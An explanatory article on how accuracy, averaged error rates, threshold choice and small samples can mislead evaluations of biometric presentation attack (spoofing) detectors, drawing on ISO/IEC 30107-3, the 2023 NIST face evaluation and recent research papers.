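# Why accuracy and error rates can mislead when testing biometric presentation attack detectors

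## What presentation attack detectors do and how they are scored

Biometric systems recognise people by a trait such as the face, a fingerprint, the iris or the voice. In a presentation attack, someone presents a fake or altered trait to the sensor to impersonate another person or to avoid being recognised. An attacker can hold a printed photograph up to the camera, wear a silicone mask, press a gelatine cast onto a fingerprint reader or play a recording into the microphone. Presentation attack detection (PAD), also known as liveness detection, automatically classifies each presentation as an attack or as genuine.

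Researchers usually judge a detector by its error rates on a fixed set of recorded presentations. These rates are easy to compute and compare, but a detector with excellent error rates can still fail badly against real attackers. Much of the vocabulary needed to explain why comes from an international testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023).

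### From the camera to the decision

When a customer logs in to a banking app with their face, the phone's camera captures an image. Software finds the face and passes it to the detector, which computes a score. Conventions for the score differ. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) describes a large test at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in which every algorithm had to return a number between −1, for a confident "no attack", and +1, for a confident "attack". The system then compares the score with a threshold, the value at which the decision changes from genuine to attack. If the score falls on the attack side, the app refuses the login or asks for another try. Otherwise a second component, the matcher, compares the face with the one the customer enrolled.

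The detector and the matcher do different jobs. If a thief picks up the phone and shows it their own face, nothing about the presentation is fake, so the detector ought to let it through and the matcher should reject it. *Introduction to presentation attack detection*, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, calls this person a zero-effort impostor. If someone shows the phone a good photograph of the customer instead, the matcher may well accept it because the face is the right one, so the detector has to reject it.

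An impostor therefore has to get past the detector, any checks on image quality, and the matcher. The Czech adoption of the standard, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), from the database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, sets out three levels of evaluation: the detector alone, the capture system (where the tester may see only whether the device acquired a sample), and the full system including the matcher. A low error rate at one level doesn't imply a low error rate at another, since a mask that gets past the detector may still fail to match anybody.

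### Attacks, attackers and detectors

A bona fide presentation is a normal one by a real person who is not trying to deceive the system. ISO/IEC count every good-faith presentation as bona fide, including those by people with little training or skill. A tester who tests only perfectly clean fingers will find fewer false alarms than the users of a real fingerprint reader.

Testers group attacks by how the fake was made. Fake fingers cast from the same silicone by the same method form one group, even though each carries a different person's ridge pattern. The standard's term for such a group is "presentation attack instrument species", and people in the field also call it a "recipe". "Attack type" is a plainer name, but ISO/IEC use it in a wider sense that includes the attacker's aim and the degree of supervision. For faces, *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack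 Detection* (Pooshideh, 2022) lists flat attacks, such as prints, photos with the eyes cut out and videos replayed on a screen, and solid ones, such as masks and mannequins.

How well detectors work also depends on the attacker's aim. In impersonation, the attacker wants the system to take them for someone else, for example to get into a bank account. In evasion, they want the system not to recognise them, for example when entering a casino, so they don't need to match anyone. Ngan and colleagues tested the two as separate tasks, and the algorithms generally detected impersonation better than evasion on the same attack images. For flexile silicone masks, with 1% of genuine images flagged by mistake, the best algorithm for impersonation missed no attacks, while the best algorithm for evasion missed 5%.

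Detectors also differ in the input they use. An active detector requires the user to do something, such as blink or turn the head, and checks the response. A passive detector analyses the image or video without requiring any action. Some systems add hardware, such as infrared lighting or a depth sensor. NIST tested only passive software on ordinary colour images, so its figures don't measure how well a phone that flashes coloured light at the user's face detects attacks.

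All of these attacks happen in front of the sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker instead feeds a digital image, video or sound into the system behind the sensor, for instance through a virtual camera that the app cannot easily tell from the real one. A deepfake video is a presentation attack when played on a tablet in front of the camera and an injection attack when fed in through a virtual camera. Injection attacks require separate testing, and an error rate for presentation attacks does not cover them.

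### Training, development and test data

Most current detectors are machine-learning models, and their developers divide the available recordings into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the development set, also called the validation set, to choose settings, including the threshold. They should use the test set only to measure how well the finished detector performs.

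Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026) followed this routine in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, using four public datasets of printed and replayed faces. From one of these, Replay-Attack, they used 7,199 video frames for training, 7,200 for development and 9,600 for testing. They set the threshold on the development frames and applied it unchanged to the test frames. Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2026) used a different rule in *Diff-IrisPAD*. They trained an iris detector without attack images and set the threshold to reject about 10% of the genuine development images. The choice of threshold can distort a reported error rate considerably.

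### The error rates, worked through

An invented test set contains 800 presentations, of which 400 are bona fide, 300 are printed photos and 100 are silicone masks. The detector scores each one from 0 to 1 and classifies anything at or above the threshold as an attack. The table gives the number of wrong decisions at four thresholds.

| Presentations | Total | Wrong at 0.3 | Wrong at 0.4 | Wrong at 0.5 | Wrong at 0.6 |
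|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bona fide | 400 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Printed photos | 300 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Silicone masks | 100 | 8 | 17 | 30 | 45 |

The standard defines two basic rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one type that the detector passes as bona fide. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of bona fide presentations that it flags as attacks. The other common measures combine the two kinds of error. The table below gives the results with the threshold at 0.5, except in the last row.

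| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all presentations | (388 + 294 + 70) ÷ 800 = 94% |
| APCER, printed photos | missed photos ÷ all photos | 6 ÷ 300 = 2% |
| APCER, silicone masks | missed masks ÷ all masks | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% |
| BPCER | flagged bona fide ÷ all bona fide | 12 ÷ 400 = 3% |
| Half total error rate (HTER) | (share of all attacks missed + BPCER) ÷ 2 | (9% + 3%) ÷ 2 = 6% |
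| Average classification error rate (ACER) | (highest APCER of any type + BPCER) ÷ 2 | (30% + 3%) ÷ 2 = 16.5% |
| Equal error rate (EER) | the error at the threshold where the share of all attacks missed equals BPCER | 20 ÷ 400 = 5%, at threshold 0.4 |

Accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of attacks in the test set. Of the 9,600 Replay-Attack test frames that Lorenz and colleagues used, 8,000 are attacks. A detector that labeled every frame an attack would be 83% accurate but would lock out every genuine user. HTER and ACER avoid this particular problem by giving the two kinds of error equal weight, regardless of how many attack and genuine samples the test set contains.

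ACER has more than one definition. *Deep Pixel-wise Binary Supervision for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (George and Marcel, 2019) uses the formula in the table, with the worst attack type, for tests within a dataset of printed and replayed faces. Idiap's introduction uses ACER as the PAD name for HTER. For the same detector and the same errors in the invented data, the first definition gives 16.5% and the second gives 6%. Readers comparing ACERs from two papers need to check which definition each paper uses.

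Testers must also decide how to count images that the software cannot process. Ngan and colleagues counted each of these images as a detected attack, so a failure on a genuine image raised BPCER and a failure on an attack image lowered APCER. The standard requires testers to report separately how often the detector gives no response.

All of these rates depend on the detector's threshold. BPCER is the share of bona fide scores at or above the threshold, and APCER is the share of an attack type's scores below it. Raising the threshold can therefore never increase BPCER or reduce APCER. In the invented example, raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts false alarms from 10% to 1% of genuine users but increases the share of masks let through from 8% to 45%.

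Real detectors behave the same way. In the NIST test, an algorithm from Kakao Brain missed 7% of attacks of one undisclosed type when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine images. When the threshold was set to miss only 1% of those attacks, the algorithm flagged 10.5% of genuine images. Which setting is better depends on the application. Ngan and colleagues suggest that an operator of automated border gates, which handle large numbers of mostly honest travellers, would want few false alarms, while a bank protecting accounts might accept more of them to stop fraud.

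### What ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers

The standard is meant to make such tests and their reports comparable in form. The current, second edition covers principles and methods for assessing the performance of PAD mechanisms, the reporting of results, and a classification of known attack types. It does not cover the standardisation of specific PAD mechanisms, detailed information about countermeasures, algorithms or sensors, or "overall system-level security or vulnerability assessment". It covers only attacks at the capture device during presentation, which excludes injection. A laboratory can therefore test a detector in full conformity with the standard without anyone having examined whether the banking app that uses it is secure.

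The current edition does not define ACER. Under its clause on testing detectors, as reproduced in ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3, reporting any aggregate of APCER and BPCER is "not conformant", with half total error rate given as the example. *Biometric Presentation Attack Detection* (2019), a study of fingerprint detectors, already described averaging the two rates as deprecated, and Sharma and colleagues trace the deprecation to the 2017 edition.

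Researchers still use the averages, partly to compare their results with older ones. Sharma and colleagues report an ACER despite noting its status. Lorenz and colleagues present theirs as following ISO/IEC 30107-3, but they cite a 2016 draft. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives its main results as mean HTER. Readers of this literature therefore need to understand both ACER and HTER.

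Testers who want a single number may instead report BPCER at a fixed APCER. "BPCER20" is the BPCER when APCER is 5%, or one in twenty. *FD-MAD* (2026), a paper on detecting face images that blend two people, reports BPCER at APCERs of 1% and 20%. This keeps the two errors separate and shows how often the detector mistakes genuine users for attackers when its rate of missed attacks is held to a chosen level. For security decisions, the standard recommends using the APCER of the most successful attack type within the attacker's means, since a capable attacker would use that type.

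In 2023 the standard added one combined figure, but for full systems. It is the sum of the share of impostor attacks that the system accepts and the share of genuine users that it rejects. The standard illustrates why both rates matter with a system that accepts no attacks but rejects 65% of its genuine users.

### What a test-set error rate estimates

If the presentations in a test set are a fair sample of a larger population, the error rate on them estimates the error rate for that population. Testers can reasonably hope to get a fair sample of bona fide presentations, because they can recruit people who resemble the future users and record them under similar conditions.

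There is no fixed population of attacks to sample from. ISO/IEC point out that, for fingerprints, variations in material, thickness, moisture and manufacture make it easy to define tens of thousands of attack types from current materials alone, and that even results from testing all of them would not apply to new materials. They conclude that testers cannot assume that error rates measured on one set of attacks apply to a different set.

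In the invented example, printed photos were 75% of the attacks and masks were 25%, so the share of all attacks missed was 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 30% = 9%. The tester chose those proportions. An attacker who learns that masks work can use only masks, or switch to an attack type for which nobody has measured an APCER.

Recording conditions can matter as much as the type of attack. Lorenz and colleagues tested models on four datasets, all of which contain printed photos and replays. The model that did best when trained and tested on the same dataset had a mean ACER of 1.6% in that setting, but 32.0% when tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on.

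A test-set error rate estimates how the detector performs on data like the test set. But the operator needs to know what share of attacks will get through at the current threshold when attackers choose their methods after the test and can keep using whatever works.

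## How averages hide the attack that works

Suppose a laboratory tests a face detector with 900 printed photos, 100 silicone masks and 1,000 bona fide presentations. The detector misses 9 photos and 60 masks, and wrongly rejects 20 of the bona fide presentations. That is 89 errors in 2,000 decisions, so its accuracy is 95.55%. Its pooled APCER, the share of all attacks it misses regardless of type, is 69 ÷ 1,000 = 6.9%. Its BPCER, the share of bona fide presentations it rejects, is 2%, and averaging the two rates gives an ACER of 4.45%. The detector looks fairly good by these figures, but an attacker who wears a mask gets past it 60% of the time.

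### The mix of attacks in the test

The pooled APCER is low because photos, which the detector handles well, make up 90% of the attacks: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%. Photos are much cheaper and quicker to make than masks, so a tester can easily end up with far more of them. The table below gives the same detector's results for different mixes of 1,000 attacks, each tested alongside 1,000 bona fide presentations.

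| Photos to masks | Pooled APCER | ACER (pooled) | Accuracy | APCER, masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 1.59% | 1.8% | 98.2% | 60% |
| 9 to 1 | 6.9% | 4.45% | 95.55% | 60% |
| 1 to 1 | 30.5% | 16.25% | 83.75% | 60% |
| 1 to 9 | 54.1% | 28.05% | 71.95% | 60% |

The mix of attacks can also decide which of two detectors looks better. Suppose a competitor's detector misses 8% of photos and 10% of masks. On the 9-to-1 test set its pooled APCER is 8.2%, worse than the first detector's 6.9%. Once masks make up more than about 12% of the attacks, the competitor's detector has the lower pooled APCER. An attacker who can use either type would choose masks, which work 60% of the time against the first detector and 10% of the time against the competitor's.

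*Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion* (2019) uses a version of ACER based on the worst attack type. With that version, the first detector's ACER would be 31% instead of 4.45%.

Pooling has been a problem in LivDet-Iris, a series of public contests for iris detectors. The survey *Presentation Attack Detection for Iris Recognition* (Czajka and Bowyer, 2018) reports that the best algorithm of 2013 detected 88% of printed irises while rejecting 5% of genuine eyes. For patterned contact lenses, it detected 93% but rejected 30% of genuine eyes. The organisers of the 2015 contest did not separate printouts from lenses, and published averages that suggested a large improvement, with the best APCER falling from 9.98% to 5.48%. Readers could not tell from those averages how much of the improvement applied to lenses.

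A detector's error rate against the hardest attack can be much higher than its average. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, tested three detectors of synthetic speech on audio files from 164 speech synthesizers. The most robust detector had an average EER of 8%, but its EER against the hardest synthesizer was between 31% and 90%, depending on which genuine speech they used for comparison. An EER above 50% means the detector tends to score the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings. Kwok and colleagues also point out that a pooled EER gives more weight to synthesizers with more samples, because the threshold balances errors over the whole set and a synthesizer with few samples has little effect on it.

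A pooled BPCER can hide differences between genuine users in the same way. One of the three speech detectors had an average EER of 1% when the genuine speech came from a news-style corpus and 22% when it came from celebrity interviews. For faces, Ngan and colleagues compared false alarms across race and sex groups in their NIST test. They found that the differences varied by algorithm, with no obvious trend against a particular group.

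### When attacks are rare

Half of the presentations in the example are attacks, but the proportion is likely to be far smaller in normal use. If one presentation in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. A detector with an APCER of 7% and a BPCER of 2% is only 98% accurate, although it stops most attacks.

In 100,000 presentations there would be 100 attacks, of which the working detector would catch 93. It would also flag 2% of the 99,900 genuine presentations, or 1,998 people. Only 93 of its 2,091 alarms, about 4%, would be real attacks. In general, if *a* is the proportion of presentations that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

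*a*(1 − APCER) ÷ [*a*(1 − APCER) + (1 − *a*)BPCER].

When *a* is small, false alarms dominate this formula. Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 4.8%, while cutting BPCER from 2% to 0.1%, with APCER unchanged, would raise it to 48%.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this point to a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson argued that a network intrusion detector needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, apply it to deepfake calls. They consider a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and lets through 99% of legitimate interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the defence's interventions are aimed at real attacks. That figure falls to 8.3% if one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, and to 0.9%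 if one in 10,000 is.

APCER for a single attack type and BPCER are preferable to accuracy partly because they don't depend on how rare attacks are. But an operator paying staff to review alarms also needs to know what share of them are real. Ho and colleagues recommend calculating this share for a range of plausible attack rates, since operators rarely know the true rate precisely. They also suggest checking only high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic. A low share of real alarms may be acceptable if staff can resolve each alarm with a phone call and a missed attack would mean losing a large transfer.

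### How attackers choose

Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2020), in *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection against Rational Attackers*, model the choice of attack as a game in which the defender moves first. The defender picks a detector, and the attacker then picks the type of attack with the highest expected payoff. They write the payoff as

*u* = *r*(1 − *p*) − *f p* − *c*,

where *r* is the reward for success, *p* is the probability that the detector catches this type of attack, *f* is the cost of getting caught and *c* is the cost of making the attack. They assume that attackers can estimate *p* fairly accurately by trial and error and by learning from other attackers.

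Suppose a successful attack on the first detector above is worth £1,000, getting caught costs £200, a photo costs £1 and a mask costs £300. The expected payoff is −£189 for a photo and +£220 for a mask, so the attacker uses a mask. If all attacks cost the same, the attacker picks the type with the lowest detection rate. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar conclude that the defender should maximise the lowest detection rate rather than the average across known attacks.

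Their conclusion assumes that every attack within the attacker's budget costs nothing, which they call a worst-case assumption. If masks cost £600 in the example, the expected payoff would be −£80 and a rational attacker would not attack. The attack type a detector is worst at catching may therefore matter little if it is expensive and the reward is small.

Attackers also have different means. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar suggest dividing them into groups, for instance by budget, finding the most effective attack available to each group, and weighting the results by group size. If 90% of attackers can afford only photos and 10% can afford masks, the expected success rate against the first detector is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%. This equals the pooled APCER, so the pooled figure would be correct for that population. But the tester would need to know the group sizes, and Khodabakhsh and Akhtar note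 that such statistics are often unavailable. The groups can also change, for example if someone starts selling cheap masks.

An operator's records are a poor guide to the mix of attacks, because they contain mainly the attacks the detector catches. If there were nine photo attacks for every mask attack, masks would make up 4% of the attacks the first detector catches and 87% of those it misses.

### Testing each type separately

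The international standard defines APCER separately for each attack type instead of pooling the results. For security decisions, it recommends using the highest rate among attacks within the attacker's means. It expresses those means as "attack potential", a measure of the effort an attack takes, based on factors such as time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product. ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3 also supports using the highest rate because attackers may use methods that the laboratory never tried. It adds that the actual rate would be lower if attackers knew less than the testers and chose their methods at random or by how easy they were to produce.

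The attack potential a tester chooses can determine the result. If the tester judges silicone masks too difficult for the attackers a product has to resist and leaves them out, the first detector's worst APCER falls from 60% to 1%. Readers therefore need to know which attack types the tester excluded as too difficult.

Even the APCER for one type is an average over individual fakes. Suppose a laboratory makes 50 masks by the same method and presents each one 20 times, and the detector misses 20 of the 1,000 presentations. The APCER is 2%. The misses could come from 20 different masks that each got through once, or from one mask that got through all 20 times. In the second case, an attacker who owns that mask can get in whenever they like. The standard requires testers to break down the counts of correct and incorrect decisions further, including by test subject and by the person whose trait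 the fake copies, which makes such patterns easier to see.

This is also why security evaluators fail a detector if a single fake repeatedly gets past it. Under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, a detector must first reach a required level of performance, and then the evaluator tries to defeat it. ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes a case in which a product passes the first stage, but the evaluator then builds a "golden fake" that reliably gets through. The product fails, however good its error rates were, if the attack is within the chosen attack potential.

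Czajka and Bowyer describe a stricter rule in the 2017 edition, under which testers should count an attack instrument as successful if it succeeds even once. A single success could be a fluke, so the current text suggests testing in two phases. The evaluator first tries many fakes, then extensively tests those that got through. Under the strictest version, a fake that succeeds once in each phase counts as a successful attack. This takes far fewer presentations than estimating an error rate, because the evaluator only has to show that the attack can be repeated.

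The approach is suited to deciding whether a product is secure enough to certify. It is less helpful to a buyer choosing between products that all fail, because the buyer still needs to know how often each attack works and how hard it is to carry out.

### NIST's 2023 evaluation

The NIST test by Ngan and colleagues shows how much reporting results by attack type can reveal. In January and February 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 algorithms for detecting impersonation, 27 of which were also meant to detect evasion. NIST ran them on its own computers, using about 21,000 genuine images and 20,000 attack attempts in nine categories, and the developers never saw the images.

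NIST originally planned to keep all nine attack types secret, although each was publicly documented. It wanted developers to build detectors that work broadly instead of tuning them to particular attacks, and it noted that real attackers don't advertise their methods. After seeing the results, it named the three types that several developers detected well and left the other six unnamed. The table gives the lowest APCER any algorithm achieved for each type on still images, with the threshold set to flag 1% of genuine images by mistake. A dash means NIST did not use the type for that task.

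| Attack type | Best APCER, impersonation | Best APCER, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 7% | 13% |
| Type 2 (undisclosed) | – | 12% |
| Type 3, flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 13% | 62% |
| Type 5 (undisclosed) | – | 0% |
| Type 6, protective face mask | – | 0% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 1.2% | 14% |
| Type 8, printed or replayed photo | 0% | 0.9% |
| Type 9 (undisclosed) | – | 5.2% |

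Type 4 attacks stand out because the best algorithms missed 62% of them in the evasion task. To miss only 1% of them, the best algorithm would have had to wrongly flag about 19% of genuine images in the evasion task and 20% in the impersonation task. Even printed and replayed photos became harder to detect when NIST zoomed in to hide the edges of the photo and the attacker's hands.

The table also makes detection look better than any single product achieves, because different algorithms did best on different attack types. Four algorithms missed no printed or replayed photos in the impersonation task, but each missed at least 42% of Type 4 attacks. In the evasion task, two algorithms from Rank One Computing missed no protective face masks but missed 73% of Type 5 attacks. However, NIST found that adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms beat the best single algorithm for every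 impersonation type and most evasion types.

One of the four algorithms that missed no photos came from the company ID R&D. In the impersonation task, it missed 0% of printed and replayed photos, 2% of silicone masks, 10% of Type 1 attacks and 42% of both Type 4 and Type 7 attacks. Pooling these results, weighted by the number of original images of each type, would give an APCER of about 29%, mainly because NIST had 4,573 images of Type 7 attacks. If NIST had used only 207 Type 7 images, the number it had of silicone masks, the pooled APCER would be about 13%.

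Biometric Update's trade news report *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* described the best software as good enough for businesses to be confident of catching most spoof attempts. The results support this for printed and replayed photos. Whether it holds for the other types depends on which software a business buys and which attacks it faces. The report did not mention the high error rates for Type 4.

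The figures are more than three years old and are weak evidence of how current products perform. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) describes newer tests by the US Department of Homeland Security.

### Uses of averages and limits of the worst case

Averages are still useful to an operator who knows which attacks to expect. The operator can weight the error rate for each type of attack by its expected frequency and estimate how many attacks will get through, which helps with budgeting for fraud losses or choosing between products. The estimate holds as long as attackers don't change their methods in response to the new detector.

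Researchers also need to rank methods across many attack types. *VISER* (2026), a study of iris detectors, ranks them by their average APCER over several types, including printouts, artificial eyes and patterned contact lenses. If each type has equal weight, the number of images of each type no longer affects the ranking, but good results on most types can still hide a very bad result on one.

Rankings by average need particular care when the differences are small. Yusuf and colleagues report a mean HTER of 3.74% for their face detector and 4.02% for the next best method, pooling all attacks in one APCER. The mean covers four tests on different datasets, and other methods beat theirs on two of them. A reader cannot tell from these figures which method is better against a particular type of attack.

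The worst-case rate has weaknesses too. Two detectors with the same worst-case rate can differ greatly on the other attack types. The highest rate may also come from a type with few samples, where the confidence interval is wide. NIST, for example, had only 105 images of Type 2.

A worst case also covers only the types of attack that somebody tested. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) presents a dataset of attacks made with nylon masks worn over the face, a type it describes as new. A worst-case APCER reported before then would not have covered such masks. Adding a type to a test can raise the highest APCER but never lower it. Sampling error aside, an attacker free to choose any method could therefore achieve at least the highest APCER in a test report under the same conditions.

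## How thresholds and small samples distort error rates

An operator has to choose a detector's threshold before any attacks occur, but a researcher with a labelled test set can choose it afterwards. Finding the EER, for example, requires knowing which test presentations are attacks. HTER has the same problem if the researcher uses the test labels to pick its threshold. In both cases, the result describes the detector at a setting that no operator could have selected beforehand.

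### When a new camera shifts the scores

Suppose a detector gives each face a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means genuine (the reverse of the earlier example). On the developer's camera, scores are spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.80 for genuine faces and between 0.30 and 0.50 for attacks. The developer sets the threshold at 0.55, and the detector makes no errors. The operator then installs a different camera, and every score falls by 0.15. The table also shows the effect of a 0.15 rise instead.

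| Camera | Genuine scores | Attack scores | EER | BPCER at 0.55 | APCER at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's camera | 0.60–0.80 | 0.30–0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New camera, scores fall | 0.45–0.65 | 0.15–0.35 | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| New camera, scores rise | 0.75–0.95 | 0.45–0.65 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

When the scores fall, every genuine face still scores higher than every attack. A researcher with labels from the new camera could move the threshold to 0.40 and report an EER of 0%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random genuine face outscores a random attack, would be 100%. But the operator's threshold is still 0.55, so the system turns away half of its genuine users. When the scores rise, the system lets in half of the attacks, and the operator may take longer to notice because attackers who get in don't report the error.

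The EER still shows that the detector can separate attacks from genuine faces on the new camera and that the operator only needs to adjust the threshold. It is therefore reasonable for comparing how well two models separate the classes, but it is a poor estimate of the error rate in use.

A detector with a fixed threshold can miss attacks in one dataset and reject genuine faces in another. In *Generalized Presentation Attack Detection*, Costa-Pazo, Jiménez-Cabello and colleagues (2019) combined ten public face datasets, trained detectors on nine of them and tested on the tenth. They set each threshold at the EER of the development data and kept it fixed for testing. One detector, which used measurements of image quality, missed 90% of the attacks in the HKBU dataset and rejected no genuine faces. In 3DMAD, it missed no attacks and rejected 58% of genuine faces. Both datasets contain the same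 broad type of attack, rigid masks.

Opposite shifts in the scores would produce this pattern. Poor separation between masks and faces could also have contributed, but the two error rates alone don't show how much. In a separate test, Costa-Pazo and colleagues trained on difficult recording conditions and tested on good ones. A second detector, based on colour and texture, had an APCER of 93% and a BPCER of 17%, which they attribute to a very large shift in the working point.

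### Fixing the threshold in advance

The remedy is to choose the threshold on development data, freeze it, and then report BPCER and the APCER for each attack type on the test data. If the developer aims for a BPCER of 1% and the test gives 12%, the gap is a useful result because it shows that the threshold did not transfer to the test data.

Setting the threshold for a target BPCER is more practical than setting it at the EER because it requires only genuine presentations, which an operator can collect on the actual camera before launch. The EER threshold also depends on which attacks the developer included in the development set. Adding harder attacks moves it, even if the users and the camera stay the same.

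Anyone reporting APCER at a given BPCER should therefore state which genuine presentations the BPCER refers to. In the NIST evaluation, Ngan and colleagues calculated both rates from the test scores, so the 1% BPCER in their main results holds for NIST's genuine images. An operator who used one of their thresholds could get a different BPCER with other users or cameras. But when they compared demographic groups, Ngan and colleagues took the threshold that flagged about 3% of white men and applied the same threshold to everyone else.

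### How recent face papers choose it

Four face papers from 2026 report HTER on datasets that their detectors were not trained on. This test is meant to be demanding, but its difficulty depends partly on where the threshold came from.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) calls its threshold "predetermined" but defines it as the EER point on the testing set. The two error rates are equal at that point, so their average, the HTER, equals the EER. The paper does state this rule, so readers can interpret the figures correctly.

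*DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) chooses the threshold that maximises Youden's index on "the corresponding validation split". Youden's index is the share of attacks caught plus the share of genuine faces accepted, minus 1. This equals 1 − 2 × HTER, so maximising it is the same as minimising HTER on the validation images. The paper does not state whether those images come from the training datasets or the held-out dataset. If they come from the held-out dataset, the choice of threshold benefited from labelled attacks from the new setting.

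Ibrahim and colleagues report an average HTER of 9.09%, against 9.57% for the next best method. If the two methods used different threshold rules, that alone could explain the gap of about half a percentage point and affect their ranking.

The other two papers give no rule for the threshold behind their main results. *From Intuition to Investigation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a fixed threshold of 0.5, but only for some auxiliary classifiers that helped label training data. It reports an HTER of 0.00% and an AUC of 100% on one test dataset, CASIA-MFSD. Readers cannot tell whether this zero is evidence that the threshold transfers to new cameras. It is if the researchers fixed the threshold on their training dataset, but when the AUC is 100%, a threshold picked from the test labels always gives an HTER of zero.

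*Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports HTER and AUC for nine combinations of training and test dataset. For one of these tests, it also reports error rates by attack type, most of them below 3%. Those rates would change with the threshold, so without knowing how the threshold was chosen, it is unclear whether an operator could have achieved them.

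In three of the nine tests, the method with the best HTER does not have the best AUC. In one of these, Jiang and colleagues get a better HTER than a rival method, MVPFAS (25.6% against 26.7%), but a worse AUC (78.3% against 79.9%). HTER, unlike AUC, depends on a threshold, so the choice of threshold may determine which method ranks first.

An HTER estimates performance in use only if the threshold was fixed without the test labels. None of the four papers clearly describes such a threshold for its main cross-dataset results, though this doesn't mean that the methods are bad.

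### No errors in *n* trials

A threshold fixed in advance still leaves the question of how many presentations the test included. Suppose a detector misses no attacks in *n* independent trials. If its true miss rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

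The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 207 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A detector that catches all ten masks in a test could still miss a quarter of such masks. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent trials with no misses.

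Published margins of error can understate the uncertainty that comes from a small sample. An algorithm from the company STCON missed none of NIST's 207 images of silicone masks, and Ngan and colleagues give its APCER as "0 ± 0". They calculated the margin by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the observed scores, with replacement, and recording how much the error rate varies. If the original sample contains no misses, the new samples can't contain any either, so the margin is always zero. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.4%. NIST also had ten videos of silicone masks, and an algorithm that detected all ten would still have an upper bound of 25.9%.

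STCON's other algorithm missed one of the same 207 images, an APCER of 0.5%. The two algorithms ranked first and second, and their results differed by one image.

Small samples make thresholds unreliable too. NIST compared still images with videos using 79 impersonation attacks and 538 genuine presentations. One miss in 79 is 1.3%, so a 1% limit on APCER allows no misses, and a single attack can determine the threshold. At that limit, one HyperVerge algorithm wrongly flagged 7% of genuine videos but 100% of genuine still images from the same recording events. One attack image with a very low attack score would be enough to cause this.

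A threshold set to keep BPCER within 1% is also unstable with 538 genuine videos, because it depends on the five or so that look most like attacks. With NIST's full set of 21,218 genuine still images, the same limit allows about 212 to be misclassified as attacks, so the threshold is much more stable.

### Why 300 photos may count as ten

The bound assumes independent trials, but images in PAD datasets are often far from independent. Consecutive video frames show the same person, object, lighting and camera, so a detector that misses one frame will probably miss the next. Similarly, thirty photos of one mask share its material, paint and flaws.

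Suppose a tester photographs ten masks 30 times each and the detector catches all 300 photos. If the photos were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the detector's miss rate would be 1%. But if the detector always reaches the same decision about every photo of a given mask, the tester has run only ten independent trials, and the bound is 25.9%.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. A common approximation for the effective number of trials is

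*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *m* is the number of photos per mask and *ρ* is the correlation between results for photos of the same mask. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 300 photos are worth about 77 independent ones and the bound is 3.8%. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth about 19 and the bound is 14%. When there are no errors, the tester can't estimate *ρ* from them, so the cautious course is to count masks.

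The Replay-Attack test set that Lorenz and colleagues used has 8,000 attack frames. Zero errors in 8,000 independent trials would give an upper bound of 0.04% on the error rate. But according to Costa-Pazo and colleagues, the whole dataset contains only 1,000 attack videos and 50 people. Counting 50 people instead of 8,000 frames would raise the bound to 5.8%.

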